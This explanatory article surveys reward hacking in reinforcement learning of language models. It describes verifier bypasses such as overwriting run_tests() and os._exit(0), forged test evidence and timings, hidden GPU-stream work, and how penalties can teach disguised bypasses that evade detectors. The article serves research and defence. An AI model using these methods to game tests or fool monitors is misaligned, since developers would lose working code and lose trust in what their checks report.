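# Penalizing detected verifier bypass in training and the risk of teaching subtler bypasses

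## What is a verifier bypass, and how does execution telemetry reveal it?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks and adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In programming and mathematics, a computer program called the verifier can do the scoring by running the submitted code or comparing an answer with a known one. This variant is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, describe it as an essential component in training models that reason at length before they answer.

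Training with a verifier assumes that a high score reflects good work. Models sometimes get the reward without the verifier checking their work, and records of what the computer ran often reveal this. Developers then have to decide what to do with that evidence, including whether to use it in the reward.

### One coding task, from prompt to update

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built a training environment out of programming puzzles. One puzzle gives two sorted lists of numbers and asks for the median of the combined list. The prompt requests a Python method called `findMedianSortedArrays` and states that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate it. The model in training is Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model. Researchers call this model the policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities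 to possible outputs.

The policy writes an answer. The training program extracts the code, runs the tests, and gives a reward of 0.5 if the code compiles, plus another 3.0 if it passes every test. Each attempt at a task, ending in a reward, is an episode (many papers say rollout). At each training step the policy makes 16 attempts at each of 16 puzzles, and the update compares attempts at the same puzzle. If five of the 16 received 3.5 and the rest received 0.5, the update makes outputs like those five more likely and outputs like the others less likely. The next step starts with this slightly changed policy. A run of 400 steps produces 102,400 episodes, far more than anyone will read.

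The update depends only on the score. Suppose one of the five high-scoring answers contained a wrong median function, followed by the policy's own definition of `run_tests()` with an empty body. In this environment, the policy's definition replaces the original, so the training program calls the empty function, no error appears, and the answer scores 3.5. Training reinforces it as strongly as the four genuine solutions. Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on their standard puzzle set in ten runs without any countermeasure. Nobody had prompted or fine-tuned the model to exploit the loophole, yet in all ten runs, answers that exploited it came to outnumber correct ones.

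### From reward hacking to verifier bypass

The general name for this is reward hacking: raising the measured reward while failing the task that the designers wanted it to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Take two reward functions, and write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect under each. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

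J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Here J₁ is the proxy, the reward used in training, and J₂ is the true reward. Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot's owner cares equally about an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen but rewards the robot only for the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 under both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0 under the proxy and 2 under the true reward.

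Skalse and colleagues also proved that if the policy may be any stochastic policy (one that can choose actions at random), every pair of reward functions is hackable, except in the uninteresting cases where the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. This standard is strict, because a pair counts as hackable if any worse policy gets a better score, whether or not training would ever reach that policy.

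Counting hacks requires a definition that applies to single episodes. Khalifa and colleagues give one for an arithmetic game in which the policy receives a solution file to complete and a test script, and may return altered versions of both. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test script passes. The true reward is 1 if the policy's expression solves the original problem. An episode is a hack when the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0, for instance because the policy rewrote the test script to always return True.

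Verifier bypass is a kind of reward hacking in which a model gets the reward without the verifier having checked the intended work. The overwritten `run_tests()` is one example, and a program that quits before the check begins is another. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes a Python solution that calls `os._exit(0)` before any real logic. The call ends the test process before any assertion runs. It also sets the exit code to 0, which by convention means success, so a verifier that checks only the exit code gives the reward.

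In another kind of bypass, the tests can run correctly while something other than the verifier writes the result. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) attacked their own verifiers while developing *Multi-step SWE*, a benchmark of long software projects. One submission left a background process running that overwrote the reward file with a 1, and the step passed. Because they staged the attack themselves, it shows that this bypass was possible but gives little evidence of how often a policy in training would find it.

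In special-casing, by contrast, all the tests run on the submitted code, and the code passes because the policy fitted it to those tests. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, lists the typical form as chains of `if` statements keyed to the exact inputs that the tests use. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark that lets coding agents read and edit the test files, puts hardcoded test cases and modified testing procedures in separate categories and counts both as reward hacking. The distinction matters when reading execution records because a special-cased solution shows the full number of tests, a normal runtime and untouched test files, just as a legitimate one does. Detecting it requires tests that the policy has never seen, and even those misclassify some solutions. Gabor and colleagues held back up to 30% of the test cases and still found three rule-of-thumb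 solutions that passed everything, along with legitimate solutions that failed one hidden case because they were slow or missed an edge case.

Some bypasses are less clear-cut because the verifier still runs in full. Khalifa and colleagues trained one model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, that never touched the test script. In every episode that counted as a hack, it changed the target number in the problem to one it could reach, so the verifier ran on a different problem. This is still a bypass by the definition above because the intended work went unchecked. A count of executed tests would not show it, but a comparison of the files would.

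Some solutions pass without meeting the task's requirements or exploiting the verifier. In a case from *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), an agent wrote all seven tests that the task requested but put them in a new file, although the grading rubric called for an existing one. The agent still passed because the verifier was too weak.

### What the records show, and what replay adds

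Execution telemetry is the record of what ran during an episode, including how many tests started and finished, how long they took, which exit codes the processes returned, which files changed, and which processes were still running at the end. Different bypasses affect different parts of this record.

If `run_tests()` is empty, a counter on the original tests stays at zero and the whole check takes almost no time. With `os._exit(0)`, the exit code looks like success, but no test has finished and the usual results summary is missing. The rewritten reward file is harder to detect from counts, since the normal number of tests may have run for the normal time. The leftover process reveals it, as does a write to the reward file by something other than the verifier. *sudo L7* (2026), another coding benchmark, records such signs for every attempt, including a reward file that exists before grading,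 a modified grader program and altered system packages.

A count of the tests that ran means little without the number that should have run. In the puzzle environment, some policies filled their own `run_tests()` with real checks, either a few easy cases from the problem statement or wrong tests that agreed with their wrong solution, so a naive counter would read above zero. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a case of missing checks that involved no AI policy. A quality gate in a software company's release process finished in 48 seconds and reported a pass, although one part had run neither of its two checks and another had run only six of eight. The gate counted failures only among the checks that had produced a result, found none, and let builds through for about two weeks. The fix compared the number of checks that ran with the number that the case definitions implied. Zeng and colleagues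 apply the same rule in their benchmark, where a step earns zero if a group of tests runs fewer cases than it declares.

Jeon's gate failed because nobody had initialized a database in that environment. Zero tests and a short runtime are therefore good evidence that a check did not happen, but poor evidence of why. File changes are ambiguous too. On the 145 *EVILGENIE* problems with clear specifications, Google's Gemini CLI agent altered the test files before testing in about one case and deleted them after its solution had passed in about five others. Gabor and colleagues attribute the deletions to training that taught the agent to clean up. A rule that flags any change to a test file would have flagged about five of these cleanups for each case of tampering.

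The policy's code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and processes. The policy may be able to forge a log kept inside the sandbox, so it also matters where the telemetry is recorded. Telemetry written outside the sandbox, where the policy cannot change it, is called a host record.

Replay adds a separate kind of evidence. It takes the work left at the end of an episode and runs it again in a clean environment with the original tests. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses the simplest form. It runs the submitted solution once against the test file the model returned and once against the original, and measures hacking as the gap between the two rewards. Making sure the environment is clean takes care. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that its acceptance check had been running inside the environment it was certifying. The team dropped 32 environments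 and rebuilt the verifier so that it starts from a fresh copy in its own container, receives only the project's git data from the agent's side, and collects results in memory instead of reading them from a report file.

Replay shows whether the work is right, and telemetry shows whether anyone checked it, so the two can give different results. For example, Wong and colleagues keep a category for answers that overwrite `run_tests()` but also solve the puzzle. These answers pass replay, and only the record of the episode shows that the original verifier never ran. A special-cased solution also passes replay if the replay uses the same tests.

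A replayed score can also differ from the reported one when no bypass has occurred. In *RewardHackingAgents* (2026), Atinafu and Cohen ran a control agent that edited nothing. With an unprotected evaluator, its reported and replayed scores still disagreed in 7 of 120 episodes with one model and 4 of 120 with another. Atinafu and Cohen therefore treat a mismatch as inconclusive unless the evaluator's code has changed or the file-access log shows a forbidden read. This rule produced no false alarms in the control episodes, but an agent that never edits a file is about the easiest test of it.

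### Detectors and their two kinds of error

A detector, which papers often call a monitor, is anything that flags an episode as a suspected bypass. It can be a fixed rule over telemetry, such as "fewer tests ran than the task declares". In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) plant known loopholes in text games, route every action through a wrapper, and flag a hack whenever an action triggers a planted loophole. This fully rule-based detector gives deterministic verdicts, but it covers only the loopholes that the designers thought of.

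A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it produces an answer. A judge is a language model that scores an episode for signs of reward hacking. Judges can respond to tricks that no rule covers, but they are less reliable. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested the leading models of January 2026 on 517 coding episodes. GPT-5.2 did best, with 63% on a score that counts both misses and false alarms. It reached 63% when given several episodes to compare, but only 45% when given one at a time.

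A detector's recall is the share of real bypasses it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of honest episodes it flags by mistake. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a broader class of exploits that includes reading hidden answers. It tests a system that monitors benchmark runs from the infrastructure side, using 60 runs that replayed known exploits and 84 honest runs. The system flagged 50 of the exploit runs and 3 of the honest runs, so its recall was 83% and its false-positive rate was 3.6%. (These figures count as unflagged the 18 runs on which the system gave no verdict for lack of evidence.) When the system did give a verdict, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 36% for a language model that saw only the transcript of the agent's actions. The difference is a fair measure of how much the infrastructure's records contribute.

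When bypasses are rare, most of a detector's flags can be false even if it catches most bypasses and flags few honest episodes. Suppose 10,000 training episodes contain 100 bypasses. A detector with the same two rates would flag 83 of the bypasses and about 350 of the 9,900 honest episodes, so about four in five flags would be false. If half of the episodes were bypasses, fewer than one in twenty flags would be false.

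### What to do when a detector fires

The direct response is to penalize flagged episodes, lowering their reward so that training discourages the bypass. In the puzzle environment, a bypass receives a reward of 3.5. A penalty equal to the correctness reward reduces this to 0.5, the same as for code that compiles but fails.

Filtering, which Wong and colleagues call screening, leaves flagged episodes out of the update altogether. They then push the policy in neither direction.

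Environment repair changes the task, the sandbox or the verifier so that the bypass no longer increases reward. After the reward-file attack, Zeng and colleagues moved the score to a channel that the agent could not write to. The overhead of repair varies. In the machine-learning tasks of Atinafu and Cohen, agents tried to alter the evaluation code in about half of the episodes. Scoring with a protected copy of that code eliminated successful tampering but added 25 to 31% to the median runtime. Sometimes the task itself needs fixing. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5, hardcoded answers on one of the 145 clear *EVILGENIE* problems and on four of the nine problems whose tests contradicted the problem statement or rejected valid answers.

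The remaining choice is to leave the reward unchanged and only record the flag, using the detector to measure how often the policy bypasses the verifier. Developers can combine these responses, for example by filtering out flagged episodes while engineers repair the environment.

Penalties are risky because they apply to the episodes a detector flags, which are not the same as the episodes that bypass the verifier. Training may teach the policy to do the task or may teach evasion, a change in behaviour or internal state that makes the detector less accurate while the bypass continues.

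## What does a policy learn when a detected bypass loses its reward?

Taking the reward away from detected bypasses makes them less likely. It also makes every other way of passing more valuable by comparison, including solving the task and using a bypass that the detector misses. A small worked example shows that a single training update can make both more likely.

### How one update treats sixteen attempts

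Wong and colleagues train their model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to DeepSeekMath, a project on mathematical reasoning. GRPO turns the comparison between attempts at the same task into a number for each attempt, called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

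Training makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the change is larger when the advantage is further from zero. Because the advantage depends on the group, the same score can have a strong effect in one group and almost none in another.

When the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the advantages of passes and failures depend only on the group's pass rate, p. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives an advantage of √((1−p)/p) for every pass and −√(p/(1−p)) for every failure, so training reinforces a pass more strongly when passes are rarer.

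Suppose the policy makes 16 attempts at one of the programming puzzles. Ten are plain bypasses that define `run_tests()` with an empty body. One is a disguised bypass, whose `run_tests()` contains checks that look real but can never fail. Three attempts solve the puzzle, and two are honest but wrong. A pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0. The puzzle environment's actual rewards of 3.5 and 0.5 would give the same advantages, because the advantage formula cancels any shift or rescaling. The detector flags all ten plain bypasses, misses the disguised one and raises no false alarms.

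| Kind of attempt | Number | Advantage with no detector | Advantage if a flagged pass scores 0 | Advantage if a flagged pass scores −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bypass | 10 | +0.38 | −0.58 | −0.73 |
| Disguised bypass | 1 | +0.38 | +1.73 | +1.60 |
| Honest pass | 3 | +0.38 | +1.73 | +1.60 |
| Honest failure | 2 | −2.65 | −0.58 | +0.44 |

(As *OR Else* (2026) notes, the values depend on how one computes the standard deviation. Dividing by 15 instead of 16 turns +1.73 into +1.68.)

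Without a detector, all fourteen passes have the same small positive advantage, and honest failure is the only behaviour that the update discourages. When flagged passes score 0, the plain bypasses change sign. Only four attempts now count as passes, so the advantage of each rises from +0.38 to +1.73. Since the update depends only on the score, it pushes the disguised bypass up exactly as hard as a correct solution, and 4.6 times as hard as it would have without the detector. (Filtering would take the ten flagged attempts out of the comparison, and a repaired verifier would fail all eleven bypasses.)

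Honest passes still get three quarters of the upward push, since they are three of the four rewarded attempts. Mroueh works out where repeated updates lead in an idealized version of GRPO, where the policy can take any form and a KL term keeps it near its starting point by penalizing departures from a reference model's probabilities. The best policy at each round multiplies the starting probability of every rewarded output by the same factor, so honest passes and disguised bypasses would keep their three-to-one ratio. If training continued until nearly every attempt passed, disguised bypasses would grow from one attempt in 16 to about one in four.

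So in the ideal case, the penalty doesn't favor honest solutions over disguised bypasses, or the reverse. In actual training runs, the policy often ends up producing mostly one or the other, for reasons the ideal case leaves out.

### When a disguise pays

Over many tasks, what matters is the average reward of each kind of behaviour. Let s be the share of honest attempts that succeed and λ the size of the penalty. Let c be the share of plain bypasses that the detector catches, and d the lower share of disguised bypasses that it catches. Disguise can also have a cost k, for instance because more elaborate code breaks more often. The average rewards are then:

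- honest work: s
- plain bypass: 1 − cλ
- disguised bypass: 1 − dλ − k

False alarms would also lower the expected reward for honest work, by λ times the false-positive rate. Suppose there are no false alarms, the policy solves 40% of its tasks, the detector catches 90% of plain bypasses and 30% of disguised ones, and disguising a bypass lowers its expected reward by 0.2.

| Penalty λ | Honest work | Plain bypass | Disguised bypass | Highest average |
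|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.80 | Plain bypass |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.73 | Plain bypass |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | Disguised bypass |
| 2 | 0.40 | −0.80 | 0.20 | Honest work |

A disguised bypass earns more than a plain one once λ(c − d) exceeds k, which here means a penalty above 0.33. It also earns more than honest work until the penalty reaches 1.33, so between those two values it is the most rewarding option. If the detector never catches the disguise, d is zero and the penalty drops out of the last formula. Honest work then earns more than the disguised bypass only if the policy solves more than 80% of its tasks, however large the penalty is.

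The top rows of the table show that a penalty can be too small to stop a bypass, even when the policy doesn't evade the detector. In *HackTrace*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems and subtracted a penalty proportional to a detector's score from the reward. In one setting, shortcuts such as rewritten tests made up 82% of passing solutions without the penalty. The share was 81% with a penalty weight of 0.5, 30% with a weight of 1, and 3% with a weight of 10. At a weight of 0.5, a shortcut with the highest detector score still earned a reward of 0.5, while an honest attempt that failed earned about zero. Wong and colleagues also found that light or infrequent penalties did nothing to stop the bypass, and that the policy learned it without first evading the detector.

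They also checked the comparison with honest work, using a simulated detector that was wrong 10% of the time. A bypass earned an average reward of 0.8 (3.5 minus 90% of the penalty of 3). An honest attempt earned about 1.25 at the roughly 35% solve rate typical when bypasses began to spread. The detector's errors were random, so disguising a bypass could not make it less likely to be caught. The model's performance after training was consistent with the comparison.

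A real detector's average catch rate can be badly misleading. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) assigned a reward of 2 to an undetected lie, 1 to a truthful answer and −1 to a detected lie. If the detector catches a share t of lies, an average lie earns 2 − 3t, which is less than the reward for truth when t exceeds one third. Yet policies trained with GRPO lied in more than 85% of their answers once the catch rate fell below roughly 70 to 75%, even though catching half of all lies should have been enough by this arithmetic. Cundy and Gleave had measured the catch rate on lies in their dataset, which is c in the notation above. The outcome depended instead on d, because the policies went on to tell lies of a kind that the detector almost always missed.

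### Whether the policy ever produces the disguise

A disguised bypass that would earn reward has no effect on training until the policy produces it. GRPO learns only from the policy's own attempts, and *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) points out that the expected reinforcement of an option is proportional to its current probability. With 256 episodes per step, a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 attempts appears about once every 39 steps, or about ten times in a 400-step run. One that occurs once in a million attempts has about a 10% chance of appearing at all in that run.

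A bypass that is rare at the start of training can still take over. In an earlier blog post on the puzzle environment, *Steering RL Training* (2025), Wong, Engels and Nanda found that the untrained model overwrote the test function, or tried to, in 0.09% of its outputs, about one episode every four steps. Bypasses nevertheless outnumbered correct answers within 80 to 100 steps. A disguised version of the same trick may start out ten or a hundred times rarer, but the penalty gives it a large advantage each time it appears. A policy that already bypasses the verifier in most episodes also produces many accidental variants of the bypass, any of which might go unflagged, and this is a reason to apply a penalty from the first step rather than after the bypass has spread.

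Cundy and Gleave's results suggest that exploration matters a great deal. They used the same preference data with GRPO and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on a fixed set of paired answers without having it generate new ones. DPO kept deception under 25% at realistic catch rates, and its policies had little opportunity to learn which lies escaped detection.

A strong KL term also limits exploration, because it keeps the policy from drifting far from its starting point toward unusual outputs. When Cundy and Gleave trained with GRPO at a catch rate of about 70%, deception fell toward zero as they strengthened the term. With a weak term, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, and with the weakest they all followed one stilted template that opened with "Responding with caution" and happened to score well. Cundy and Gleave doubt that a strong KL term is practical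 for the largest models, whose developers have been lowering it. A strong term also restrains useful learning.

### Whether honest work succeeds often enough

If the puzzle in the sixteen-attempt example were so hard that all five honest attempts failed, the disguised bypass would be the only pass in the group. Its advantage would be +3.87 and the other fifteen attempts would get −0.26 each, so the update would reinforce only the bypass.

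As expected, Wong and colleagues found less reward hacking on easier puzzles. The untrained model solved 20% of their standard puzzles and 49% of an easier set. With no detector, all runs on the standard set ended in reward hacking, but only 60% of runs on the easier set did. When hacking did emerge on the easier set, it emerged about 70 steps later on average. Easier puzzles also reduced hacking in runs with a detector's penalty.

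Training by itself does not reliably raise a low solve rate, either. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning mainly strengthens answers the model was already likely to give, whether or not they are right. When correct solutions were unlikely at the start, training tended to make them even less likely. Penalizing bypasses on such tasks removes one source of reward but does not make honest solutions easier to find.

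A bypass also has to succeed more often than its alternatives before training will reinforce it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, reports pass rates on software tasks in an environment the team had already hardened. The agent solved 60% of tasks overall. It passed 41% of the episodes in which it tampered with the evaluation harness and 72% of those in which it retrieved an existing solution. If the same gaps held within each task, ordinary training would discourage tampering and reinforce retrieval even without a detector. They may not hold, because these are averages across tasks and an agent may tamper mostly on hard tasks.

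### What plain and disguised bypasses have in common

The same network produces plain and disguised bypasses, and much of what leads to one also leads to the other. In the puzzle, both must begin a definition of `run_tests()`, and they differ only in the body, which the plain bypass leaves empty and the disguised one fills with checks that cannot fail. GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt. Penalizing ten empty definitions therefore also makes the policy less likely to begin any such definition, which makes the disguised bypass less likely too.

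Summing the advantages gives a rough measure of the update's effect. In the original group, eleven attempts define `run_tests()`. Ten of them have an advantage of −0.58 and one has +1.73, for a total of −4.04. The five attempts that don't define the function total +4.04. On balance, the update teaches the policy not to define the function, even though it also rewards the one disguised bypass.

On the puzzle that no honest attempt solves, the same sum comes out at +1.29 for the attempts that define `run_tests()`. One miss among eleven bypasses is then enough to make overwriting the function more likely. There is a simple rule behind both results, provided that flagged attempts score the same as failures. Beginning an overwrite becomes more likely whenever the share of overwrites that pass unflagged is larger than the share of honest attempts that succeed. (The sums treat each attempt's push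 on the shared token as equal, which is only approximately right.)

The effect of the penalty also depends on which options gain the probability that the penalized one loses. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia et al., 2025) derives that each alternative token gains in proportion to how likely it already was. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a stronger "squeezing effect", in which most of the freed probability goes to the most likely remaining option, especially when the penalized one is already rare.

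In the puzzle, this suggests that the same penalty can have opposite effects a few tokens apart. When the policy can either end its answer or start defining `run_tests()`, the most likely alternative to the bypass is to end the answer, which is honest. Once the definition has begun, the most likely alternative to an empty body is some other body, which leads toward a disguised bypass.

The shared effect was most helpful in the *Steering RL Training* runs with perfect detection. The researchers used the true test results to identify completed bypasses and penalized only those, and hacking stayed at about 0%. When they instead dropped such episodes from the update, failed attempts at the overwrite kept increasing and some hacking returned. The researchers suggest that the penalty also discouraged these failed attempts, although it never applied to them directly.

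### Evasion without intent

Training can produce disguised bypasses even if the policy doesn't plan to disguise them. The policy's attempts vary by chance, some variants go unflagged, and training makes those more common. This would happen even if the policy had no representation of the detector.

When a flagged pass scores −1, the group's mean falls below zero and an honest failure with a reward of 0 gets a positive advantage, as the last column of the first table shows. Training then encourages wrong answers merely because they are unflagged. Wong and colleagues saw runs collapse for a similar reason. In some groups, the penalty applied to most attempts, including many honest failures that the detector had flagged by mistake. The few unflagged attempts were junk, but they had the best scores in their group, so training reinforced them. The policy ended up submitting empty answers, pages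 of blank lines, or a single line that printed "Hello, world!". These answers solved nothing, but they weren't deceptive because they didn't conceal anything. Only 12 of the project's 670 runs collapsed, two of them for another reason, but 40% of runs under the heaviest penalty did.

In another of their runs, the policy never used the bypass. The detector was a probe set to a low threshold, and early in training it wrongly flagged about 60% of attempts. Over 400 steps, the flags fell almost to zero. The penalty rewarded low probe scores, and the policy's internal activations had shifted in the direction that lowers them.

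When a detector stops flagging bypasses, developers can't conclude that the policy has stopped bypassing the verifier. If the policy's outputs are evading the detector, that alone doesn't show that the policy intends to deceive.

### Could penalties teach honesty instead?

One optimistic view is that penalizing the bypasses a detector catches will also remove the ones it misses. In the project proposal *Does training against misalignment remove it?*, Clymer (2025) expects training against caught misbehaviour to remove misbehaviour in general, on the hypothesis that "propensities flip faster than capabilities". A model that can already do the task honestly only needs to change its habits, whereas it may not yet have the skill to disguise a bypass convincingly.

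Some results fit this view. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems by penalizing its wrong answers, without ever reinforcing a correct one. Its accuracy on a standard test reached 94.0%, about the same as the 93.9% from ordinary GRPO. Penalties alone can thus bring out good behaviour, at least when the model is already capable of it, as this one was. Khalifa and colleagues penalized detected hacks in a model that earlier fine-tuning had taught to hack, and its true reward recovered and kept improving.

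How strong would this effect have to be? *When should we train against a scheming monitor?*, a blog post about models that secretly pursue goals of their own, works out a condition. It sorts the models that training might produce into aligned ones, weak schemers that the detector catches and strong schemers that it misses. Call their probabilities P(A), P(W) and P(S). Training against the detector removes the weak schemers, and the other two kinds take over their share of the probability. Let R be the factor by which training improves the odds of an aligned model over a strong schemer. The probability of a strong schemer after training is then

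P(S) / (P(S) + R × P(A)).

Since the three original probabilities add up to 1, this is smaller than P(S) only if R is greater than 1 + P(W)/P(A).

The same algebra works for the sixteen attempts, with five honest attempts, ten plain bypasses and one disguised bypass replacing the three kinds of model. R must exceed 1 + 10/5, which is 3. A penalty that left the odds between honesty and disguise unchanged would raise the disguised share from one in 16 to one in six, counting honest failures. In the untrained puzzle model, where the rate of bypasses and attempted bypasses was 0.09%, R need only be slightly above 1. By this test, penalties call for more caution when detected bypasses are common, even though training then has more examples of what to avoid.

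Nobody knows R in advance. The blog post suggests estimating it by training against some detectors and evaluating with others whose errors are unrelated, though it acknowledges that the result may not carry over to behaviour that none of them measures. The experiments of Jiang and colleagues come close to this design, because a separate model, GPT-5.4, judged whether passing solutions were honest. Their results are mixed. When the penalty came from a detector that reads the policy's activations, at a weight of 10, shortcuts fell from 82% to 3% of passing solutions and honest passes rose from 8% to 27% of all attempts, as the optimistic view predicts.

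They then gave the same weight to a detector that relied on word frequencies in the code. By step 240, shortcuts were back to 46% of passing solutions in training. Most of them no longer contained comments, and the word-frequency detector scored 339 of 344 as probably honest. The activation-based detector, which was not used in that run's reward, flagged 96% of them.

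## Which telemetry can a policy fake?

The word-frequency detector failed because the policy could change the text of its code without changing what the code did. Execution telemetry records what ran, so rewording alone does not affect it. A policy can still make telemetry misleading in two ways. It can forge the record, for example by writing a log of twelve passed tests when none ran. It can also do empty work that is recorded accurately, such as running twelve dummy tests that cannot fail or idling until the runtime looks normal.

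Keeping the record outside the sandbox prevents forgery, and signing it makes later changes detectable. Neither measure helps against empty work, because the record of it is accurate.

### Forged records and empty work

Coding agents sometimes forge records in ordinary use, without any training against a detector. Gorinevski (2026), in *Nidus*, describes a system in which agents from three model families had to attach evidence of testing to each finished feature. One agent submitted evidence marked "passed" for features it had never tested, and the project counted 78 incidents of fabricated evidence. A server now runs the tests, computes a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the test files and submits the evidence in a single step. Gorinevski notes that a compromised test runner could still produce valid hashes for tests that never ran. Even if the runner works correctly, the hash only identifies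 the test files and doesn't show that the tests check anything.

*CodeDance* (2025) trained a model to answer questions about images by writing code. When the reward favoured every successful tool call, the model sometimes submitted code that consisted only of comments. This code ran without errors, so the calls counted as successful although they contributed nothing. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes a related behaviour called "tool-call hacking", in which research agents make the calls that the reward requires but don't base their reasoning on the results.

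Agents can pass real tests without doing the required work. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), agents had to set up software projects, and some tests passed only because the agent had created its own replacement for a missing component. Telling the agents not to do this made it less common but didn't prevent it.

A host record raises the chance of catching forgery, which makes forgery a worse disguise under the earlier comparison. Dummy tests take only a few lines to write, and a host record does not make them easier to detect.

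### What each signal records

| Signal | Who writes it | What satisfies it without real checking | What it misses even when authentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test count | The test runner, often in the same process as the submitted code | Tests that cannot fail | Whether any test could have failed |
| Runtime | A timer inside the program, or a clock on the host | Idle time or pointless computation | What the program did in that time |
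| Exit code | The process that ends, or the last command in a script | Ending early with the success code | Whether the checks came first |
| Coverage | A tool loaded into the test process | Calling every function and ignoring the results | Whether anything compared the results with correct answers |
| Log files | Any program that can write to the file | Printing the expected lines | Whether the printed values came from a computation |
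| File changes | The host, by comparing files before and after | Restoring a file before the comparison | Temporary edits, and cheating inside the solution |
| Process and network counters | The operating system | Staying in one process and off the network | Any bypass that needs neither |

A policy can pad a test count with dummy tests if the task asks it to write tests or if the detector counts whatever ran. Extra tests make no difference if the host runs a fixed suite and counts only those tests. Counting only tests that pass on the policy's solution but fail on a deliberately broken one can make the count more informative, because dummy tests pass on both.

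Exit codes can mislead even when nobody fakes them, because they may describe the wrong process. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), which checks coding agents against records they cannot edit, found this error in its own scoring program. Some agents ran the tests and then displayed a file in the same command. The command returned the exit code of its last part, so the scorer counted a successful display as a passed test run.

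Coverage, the share of a program's code that runs during testing, is most useful for catching code that never runs. In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve GPT-5 at writing GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy computation on graphics processors. They found six kinds of reward hack. In one, a condition that was always true sent every call to the standard library, so the model's own kernel never ran, which a coverage record would reveal. In another, the kernel ran but the program ignored its output, and that kernel would look like normal tested code in a coverage record.

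Even an authentic log doesn't show where a value came from. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) try to identify the source by tracing each value in an agent's answer to the output of the commands it ran, the inputs it read or the text it typed. On 108 professional tasks, all five agent setups they examined had some passing runs with no traceable computation behind the answer. They acknowledge that if an agent invents a value and then has a program print it, the method can mistake the value for a computed one because it appears in genuine program output.

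### Runtime in GPU-kernel training

The best training evidence concerns runtime, because kernel-writing projects reward speed directly. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewarded each kernel for its speedup over a reference version. A GPU can run several queues of operations, called streams, at once, but the benchmark timed only the main one. In the project's first version, 82 of the 250 kernels produced by training put work on other streams. The reported 18-fold overall speedup was entirely artificial.

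Those kernels ran much of their work outside the main stream, which really did finish early. They didn't alter the clock, so signing the measurement would only have certified the false speedup. Li and colleagues found that prompt instructions were not enough to stop this, and they changed the timer to wait for every stream. Other kernels reused stored results when an input's memory address matched an earlier one, or shrank the dimensions of the problem. GitHub users discovered another trick, which postponed the computation until the correctness check, after the timing had ended.

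Agents also forge timings. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on kernel tasks without training them, rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. In 134 of these, the agent had replaced a timing function so that it reported low runtimes. In another 100, it had hidden work on a stream that the timer didn't record, and in 67 it had saved the output from the correctness check and replayed it during the timed runs. Unsloth's *RL Reward Hacking*, a documentation page for a training tool, describes similar forgery during reinforcement learning, where the model edited the timing function to show zero elapsed time. The page gives no counts, so we can't tell from it how often this happens.

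*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) addresses both problems by timing each kernel inside a complete application. The measured interval includes all work until it finishes, in any thread, stream or process, so moving work elsewhere does not hide it from the timer. The kernel also cannot modify the evaluation code.

These findings apply only partly to bypass detection. Training rewarded the kernels for short runtimes, whereas a policy that skips its tests needs to lengthen a suspiciously short runtime. That is easier, because the policy can just wait. The host can detect waiting by comparing elapsed time with processor time, since an idle process uses almost no processor time. But pointless computation uses both, so neither measurement distinguishes it from real testing.

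### From the text of the code to what ran

Kernel projects have also tried to check that the model's own kernel does the computation. The simplest checks search the code's text. In *Kevin* (2025), the model wrapped faulty kernels in code that fell back on the standard version if they failed. The project responded by giving zero reward to any answer containing `try` or `except`, which also denies reward to legitimate code that uses those words. An earlier system, AutoTriton, withheld reward from code without the marker that declares a custom kernel. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested AutoTriton's released model and found that about 10% of its answers on one part of a standard benchmark were still hacks. In some, the model declared a kernel but never called it.

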